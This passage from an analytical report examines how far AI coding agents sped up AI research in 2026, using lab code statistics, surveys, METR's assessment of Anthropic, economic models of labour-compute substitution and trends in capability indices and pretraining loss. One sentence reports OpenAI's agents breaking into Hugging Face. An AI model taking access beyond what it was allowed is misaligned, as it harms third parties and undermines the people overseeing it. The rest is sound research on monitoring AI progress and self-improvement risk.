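An eightfold rise then implies that AI writes 87.5 per cent of the code, and a 45-fold rise implies about 98 per cent. Both are roughly consistent with the published shares. At high levels the share is a poor guide to growth, because by the same formula a rise from 90 to 98 per cent means five times as much code.

Much of that code may have little value. In October 2025, during discussion of Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code, Redwood Research guessed that reaching that share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. The models have improved greatly since then, so the guess may now be too low, but AI still makes low-value code easy to generate.

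Review also limits how much extra code a laboratory can use. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become the constraint as Claude wrote more code. The Next Web says the company described this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If output per engineer rises eightfold and reviewers work at the same pace, the company has to rely on automatic checks, read each change less closely or hold some changes back.

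### What staff say they gain

Surveys cover the whole job, including parts that leave no trace in code or job logs. In December 2025 Anthropic published *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which included a survey of 132 engineers and researchers. Respondents said they used Claude for about 60 per cent of their work and estimated that it made them about 50 per cent more productive.

In informal polls in 2026, staff reported an average speedup of about 12 times. A few very high answers can produce an average like this. If nine people report a twofold speedup and one reports a hundredfold speedup, the mean is 11.8. The geometric mean of the same ten answers, which reduces the influence of extreme values, is about 3.

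METR criticised an Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small sample.

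METR's earlier work on perceived and measured speed also gave reason for doubt. METR recommended asking more people, changing the framing and offering finer-grained answers. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out a large acceleration of research before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own evaluations had shown that the model couldn't do research and development in key domains.

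To avoid the question of speed, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and 30 per cent of its compute.

These answers imply a much smaller gain than the polls do. Suppose a team's output is proportional to its headcount. If 60 per cent of the team, working with agents, produces as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same calculation for compute gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If adding people brings diminishing returns, losing 40 per cent of them reduces output by less than 40 per cent, and the implied gain is smaller still.

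Answers to the trade-off question may also reflect a reluctance to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, and a team can't easily replace someone after three months. Answers to another OpenAI question suggest that agents are worth quite a lot. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers chose the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But this result gives only a minimum for their value, and a researcher might need the agent for debugging while a colleague would be more useful for planning.

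### Everyday tasks and benchmark forecasts

Agents also succeed much less often in everyday research than some benchmarks suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these success rates to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice.

Many of those forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given probability. The 80 per cent horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. People have also estimated horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about five more points on the index.

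Google DeepMind published internal success rates with its model Gemini Argon, but for only one period. From these, Naam calculates that agents at Google succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The equivalent for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap has widened.

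The published success rates make the 16-minute figure plausible. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 46 per cent of tasks of around 3 hours and 35 per cent of those of around 6 hours, a drop of 11 percentage points when the length doubled. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the agents would succeed in 80 per cent of tasks of about 21 minutes.

However, the same calculation puts the 50 per cent horizon at well over 2 hours, nearly seven times as long. An agent that succeeds less than 80 per cent of the time can still be useful to a researcher who can check its work and step in. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 16-minute horizon at 80 per cent, because the intern works under human direction.

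METR and OpenAI also estimate task length differently. METR's figures are based on the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but someone who knows the particular field may work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, a task it labels as 16 minutes might count as more than 2 hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this difference but points out that a factor of ten would not explain the whole gap.

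Researchers also write requests quickly and expect to clarify them later, whereas a benchmark task has complete instructions and an automatic test. The adjustment for ambiguous tasks accounts for some of this difference, but it depends on judging which failures were the agent's fault. Naam's comparison is stronger evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to daily research than evidence for any exact ratio between the two.

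### Direct evidence on turnaround

The most direct published figure for turnaround comes from TechRadar, which reports that testing an experimental tool at OpenAI used to take several days and now takes one. If "several" means three to five, the speedup is three- to fivefold. Such testing probably involves a lot of coding and little training time, and Amdahl's law predicts that coding assistants will speed up that kind of work the most. One example can't show how common such gains are, and there is no comparable figure for a pretraining or reinforcement learning experiment.

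The laboratories already have much of the data they would need to measure iteration time. Their systems record when someone first changes the code, submits a job, gets the chips and receives the last result. The beginning and end of each iteration are harder to record, because a researcher may decide in conversation to test an idea and may act on the result weeks later. A laboratory could still publish the median time from the first code change to the decision about what to do next, separately for small and large experiments, and show how much of that time was spent waiting for chips or for people.

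## How much of a coding speedup reaches research output

Laboratories publish little about turnaround times, so estimates of how much a coding speedup accelerates research as a whole have to rely on economic models. The overall speedup depends on how much additional research labour the extra code is equivalent to, and on how much faster research goes when labour grows but compute for experiments doesn't.

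### A formula for labour and compute

Economists use production functions to relate the inputs of a process to its output. Most of this debate uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research progress, L the amount of research labour and K the amount of experiment compute. All three equal 1 today, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour at present. If a = 0.5, then 1 per cent more labour speeds up research by about 0.5 per cent, and so does 1 per cent more compute.

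The exponent r describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). Labour and compute are substitutes when r is positive and complements, like left and right shoes, when r is negative. At r = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L^a × K^(1−a).

Amdahl's law is the case r = −1. With compute held at 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/((1 − a) + a/L), where a is the share of time spent on the steps that speed up and L is how many times faster those steps get. So r = −1 fits a loop whose steps are fixed and done one after another. Values of r closer to 0 fit loops in which researchers can change the steps when labour is plentiful, for example by planning experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

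When r is negative, progress has a ceiling. As L grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero and Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/r). The table shows how many times faster research goes with a = 0.5 and no extra compute.

| r | σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.45 | 3.92 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
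| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.61 | 35 | No ceiling |

Doubling labour gives nearly the same result in every row. The value of r matters little for tools that make researchers two or three times as productive, though it would matter a great deal if labour increased a hundredfold.

### The economists' objection and Davidson's replies

People usually argue about r because of a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. The main objection is the compute view again, that any number of AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

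The economists' version of this objection uses values of r from other industries. Davidson quotes Epoch AI, which cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. At that value, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today without more compute. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speedup between about 2 and 100 times.

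Davidson thinks these figures are weak evidence about AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was sixfold.

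Long-run estimates of r also tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because people need time to reorganise their work around an abundant input. Reorganising a factory might take years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Another reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to frontier size count, and that the frontier moves as algorithms improve. Davidson responds that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. A commenter objects that each laboratory could still have run as many of these experiments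 as before.

Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible because abundant labour could optimise every part of the software, stop bad runs early and find better ideas. Researchers can also test an idea at a thousandth of the scale, which a washing machine factory can't do. Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. The speedup still varies considerably within that range. With a thousand times as much labour and a = 0.5, the formula gives a speedup of 10 at r = −0.2 and 32 at r = 0.

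Researchers' expectations don't narrow the range of r much. Forethought summed up its interviews by saying that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast with 900 times the labour. With a = 0.5, that corresponds to r between about −1 and −0.07, nearly the whole disputed range.

Past growth in compute and labour is a better argument against very negative values of r. A commenter on Davidson's post estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. If r were −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly worthless, but laboratories plainly still value them. Davidson accepted this as a reason to put r above −0.2. The argument is weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

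In the same exchange, Davidson acknowledged that having to run experiments one after another is a separate limit, however much compute is available. Davidson doubts that this would prevent a tenfold speedup but expects it to matter to some extent. The CES formula can't represent this limit directly because its only inputs are quantities of labour and compute.

### Estimating substitution from what laboratories buy

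Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their basic equation is:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

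K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. If compute can easily replace labour, a laboratory should buy much more compute per employee (K/H) when its price falls relative to wages (c/w).

Their estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a laboratory buys about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and progress would have no upper limit.

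Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which they based on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

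The answers are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Laboratories shifted their spending from staff towards compute while compute became far cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for staff. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive over the same period, and shifting money towards something as its price rises suggests that the buyer can't do without it.

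The data is too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate of −0.10 then depends only on how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute, which is very indirect evidence about experiments.

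The estimate of 2.58 isn't stable either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, it fell to 0.89, which makes labour and compute weak complements. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be above or below 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

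Surveying managers about doubling labour or compute could show which they value more, but it would reveal little about r. With a = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.38 if r is −0.4 and 1.41 if r is 0, and no manager can estimate the speedup precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate them better, since the factors would be 2.4 and 3.2, but managers have no experience of such a change.

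The CES formula also treats all labour as alike, whereas coding agents are much better at some research tasks than others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of AI labour available to do them. If AI labour is unlimited but people must still do the remaining tasks, the ceiling on research, relative to people working alone, is:

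(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity between tasks rather than between labour and compute. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90 per cent. Getting agents to do more kinds of work therefore eventually matters more than making them code faster. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the real ceilings could be much lower.

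### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tries to estimate how much coding agents have already added to research labour, starting from the eightfold rise in code output per engineer that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa's measure is researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI, at everything they do, to match their output with it.

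If code and other work combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function, and AI helps only with code, then:

U = M^β

U is researcher uplift, M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.83.

This is higher than the twofold limit that Amdahl's law sets for a fixed job that is half coding. But if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could not have more than doubled either, because doubling the other work would have filled all the time. The eightfold rise in code output means people changed what they do, perhaps by running more comparisons or building more tools.

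Kwa then allows for a general elasticity of substitution between code and other work. This σ again differs from the one between labour and compute. If g is how many times faster people write code per hour, and they divide their time in the best way, then:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The published figure is M, so Kwa solves for the other two.

| σ between code and other work | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
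|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5 per cent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 per cent | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code. Kwa thinks values below 0.5 are unrealistic, since Anthropic's staff surely spend more than a few per cent of their time on code.

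The stability is partly a coincidence, as Kwa points out. σ barely affects the estimate when M is near 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. But for Anthropic's later figure of 45 times its 2024 level, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 12 at σ = 2.

Even with M = 8, the estimate depends heavily on β. Uplift is 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.29 if they spent 70 per cent. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable.

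### How much of the extra code counts

The calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to a line written before 2025, but AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and with AI they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold.

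However, longer code probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Anthropic's output per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when Kwa thinks AI was writing most of the code. It then reached 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than earlier ones, although code could become more bloated as people stop reading it.

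Some of the new code comes from Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them easy. AI also seems to help less with high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments. When Kwa assumed a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code, uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The assumption that people divide their time well is harder to defend. Suppose coding becomes five times faster per hour, and researchers enjoy it so much that they raise their coding time from 50 to 80 per cent of their hours. Code output rises eightfold, as at Anthropic, but other work falls to 40 per cent of its old level. The Cobb–Douglas function gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79. If they had kept coding to half their time, code output would have risen only fivefold, but the uplift would have been 2.24.

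Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. In a comment that Kwa published with the analysis, Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Rush also questions whom the figure covers, since Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and product code doesn't necessarily advance research.

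The figure could also be higher. If AI made researchers just 1.3 times as fast at everything other than coding, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing the objections, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5. That seems a little high, because the objections could all apply at once and nobody outside Anthropic can check how the code is used. A figure between 1.5 and 2.5 fits the published evidence at least as well.

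### From researcher uplift to research speed

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. To allow for this, Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

At fixed compute, an uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). The table shows this calculation for the different views of Anthropic's code.

| View of the eightfold rise | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Research speed at fixed compute |
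|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Rush's example | 2.5 times | 1.58 | 1.29 |

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb–Douglas function, so it sets no upper limit on research speed. With the same weight on labour but r = −0.4, research speed in the top row falls from 1.77 to 1.68, and with r = −1 it falls to 1.55. For current tools, then, the disputed choice of r matters less than how much the extra code is worth.

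Doubling research speed at fixed compute would take an uplift of about 3.5 times. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, even though its engineers were writing far more code. That statement is harder to reconcile with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of 4 times, which would make research 2.14 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the fourfold gain were literal, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour.

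Growth in compute can speed up research about as much as coding agents have. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies research speed by 1.64 a year. On these figures, the total speedup from coding agents by mid-2026 was at most equal to that from about 14 months of compute growth.

Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if the research gain from AI coding assistants keeps growing as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how fast it would have to grow. In their data, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and efficiency has grown about as fast as research inputs. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent (1/6.5).

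Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code first appeared. Even if staff had become four times as productive over that span, the productivity gain would be only 9 per cent per point. Applying Greenblatt's exponent lowers the gain to about 5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point has been rising, so the calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration later.

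### Two interruptions

Models like these depend on guesses about which inputs are scarce. A more direct approach is to see what happens when a laboratory suddenly has to stop one part of its research.

From 7 August 2026, researchers could run OpenAI's coming model Astra only in more secure environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

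Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. According to OpenAI, that increase made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

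This fits the view that experiments wait for compute. Researchers evidently had other work ready to run, and if code or ideas had been the bottleneck, more of the chips would probably have sat idle. But a laboratory can nearly always fill its chips, such as by making runs longer or repeating them with new seeds. OpenAI's figures show where the GPUs went, but not whether researchers learned as much from the replacement experiments as from the ones they had to stop.

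The figures also cover only one week of reinforcement learning workloads, and they measure throughput rather than turnaround. Even if the chips stayed busy, a researcher halfway through a series of Astra experiments still had to wait or start again on another model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main pretraining run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

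If every later advance had to wait for that training run, a six-week delay would set them all back six weeks. Better algorithms could make up some of the time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six weeks of research reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 12 per cent, which would shorten a 90-day run by about 11 days. The next model would still be about a month late. A postponement of 2 to 3 days therefore makes sense only if most of the work leading to dangerous capabilities can continue without that model, or if the company can catch up later.

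That may be true, but the forecast can't establish it, because the result depends on the forecasters' assumptions about the research process. Kwa describes their treatment of labour and compute as similar to a Cobb–Douglas function, in which more of one input can always make up for less of the other. A model that made each generation of research wait for the previous generation's training run would give a much longer delay. Anthropic's later results won't easily settle the matter either, since nobody will see how the same model would have turned out if training had started on time.

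## Whether AI has sped up overall model improvement

If AI is speeding up research, models should also be improving faster than they used to. Anyone with enough of the models' test scores can check this without timing researchers at work, but it is harder to show that AI caused any change in pace.

### What "twice as fast" measures

A single benchmark tracks progress for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them by spring 2026, into one scale. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of maths questions:

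P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model is right half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73 per cent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88 per cent of the time when it is two units higher. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

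Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI, probably from a larger set of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's index depends more on hard maths.

On either index, "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year. How much improvement a point represents depends on the formula and the choice of benchmarks, so a doubled slope doesn't mean that models' usefulness grew twice as fast.

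### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside test of whether progress has accelerated is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

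METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

METR's estimate depends partly on three models the public can't use. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

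The estimate also depends on how the analyst fits the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure could be nearer the truth if Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores suggested, but could be misleading if other developers tune their models more heavily to benchmarks.

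Based on all the evidence, including what it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader ones. Team members disagreed, but most who worked on the project accepted the estimate. METR had reason to expect a smaller speed-up, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress has depended heavily on growing compute.

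### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stresses that this is uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.67 (2/1.2). That is within the range of 1.29 to 1.77 that Kwa's method gives for research speed at fixed compute, although Kwa's calculation uses earlier code figures.

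METR reached its guess partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute, which it could check because it saw Anthropic's training compute in many areas of work. Training compute makes the trend steeper only if its growth rate rises. If it triples every year, it contributes about as much to this year's progress as to last year's.

Outsiders can't repeat the check, but one later disclosure is consistent with METR's finding. Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and many with far fewer. That limit is about 30 times the compute used to pretrain Beam. Most of these models therefore did not come from enormous training runs, but the disclosure doesn't show how fast Anthropic's training compute was growing.

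METR also relied on interviews and surveys of staff, which were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Staff reported a 12-fold speedup in informal polls, but METR considered these very weak evidence. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant to researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. Models released in late 2025 came from research done earlier that year, when METR's trials found effects ranging from a slowdown to a modest time saving among open-source developers. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers had much stronger agents by the time Models 2 to 4 were in training.

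METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also concerns whether progress can continue, and a laboratory can keep improving its models even if its researchers have to wait for chips to run each experiment.

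METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, AI may soon take over more research tasks, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

### What the public can't check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them.

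Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

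METR objects that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it, so an outside expert with the same data might have reached a different figure.

The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. METR published the AECI trend, so critics can replot it and argue about the slope. They can do much less to check the 80 per cent guess or the finding about bottlenecks.

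### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public estimates rose during 2026, although they don't all measure the same thing.

| Statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| April | AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of progress |
| August risk report, public version | AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2 |
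| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about late September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| Securities filing, 10 November | Safety-policy threshold met |

The April and August statements are about AI's contribution to research, while the Haiku figure measures how much steeper the AECI trend had become, whatever the cause. The rise from "well short of" two to almost two therefore comes from the statements, and the system cards provide no evidence for or against it.

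The public and private August versions give different impressions of the same estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described an overall speedup above 2 as plausible, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

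The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes such an acceleration or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not say that current models had already produced the acceleration. Anthropic and METR now agree that the threshold applies, but they may not agree on what has already happened.

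### OpenAI's index scores and pretraining loss

If coding agents were speeding up model improvement generally, the effect should also appear at OpenAI, whose researchers use them heavily. The benchmark evidence for this is weak. In its November report, OpenAI put its internal ECI trend at 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's data, which is 17 per cent faster but well short of a doubling. OpenAI's rate is close to the 15 or so points a year that Anthropic was gaining before October 2025, though the two companies' figures use different indices.

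OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning, on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 40 per cent at GPT-4's level to 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76.

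Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Until February 2026 pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, compared with more than three years at the older rate. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.69.

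A factor of seven greatly overstates the change in research speed, because the older rate averages a large improvement and a long plateau. The loss fell by 0.08 in about a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that it then hardly moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The 2026 rate is only about twice as fast as the rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

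OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has already made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that any competing explanation has to improve on this one. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare compute within a few months.

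A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole fall. Researchers often describe loss with a formula of this kind:

L = E + A / C^α

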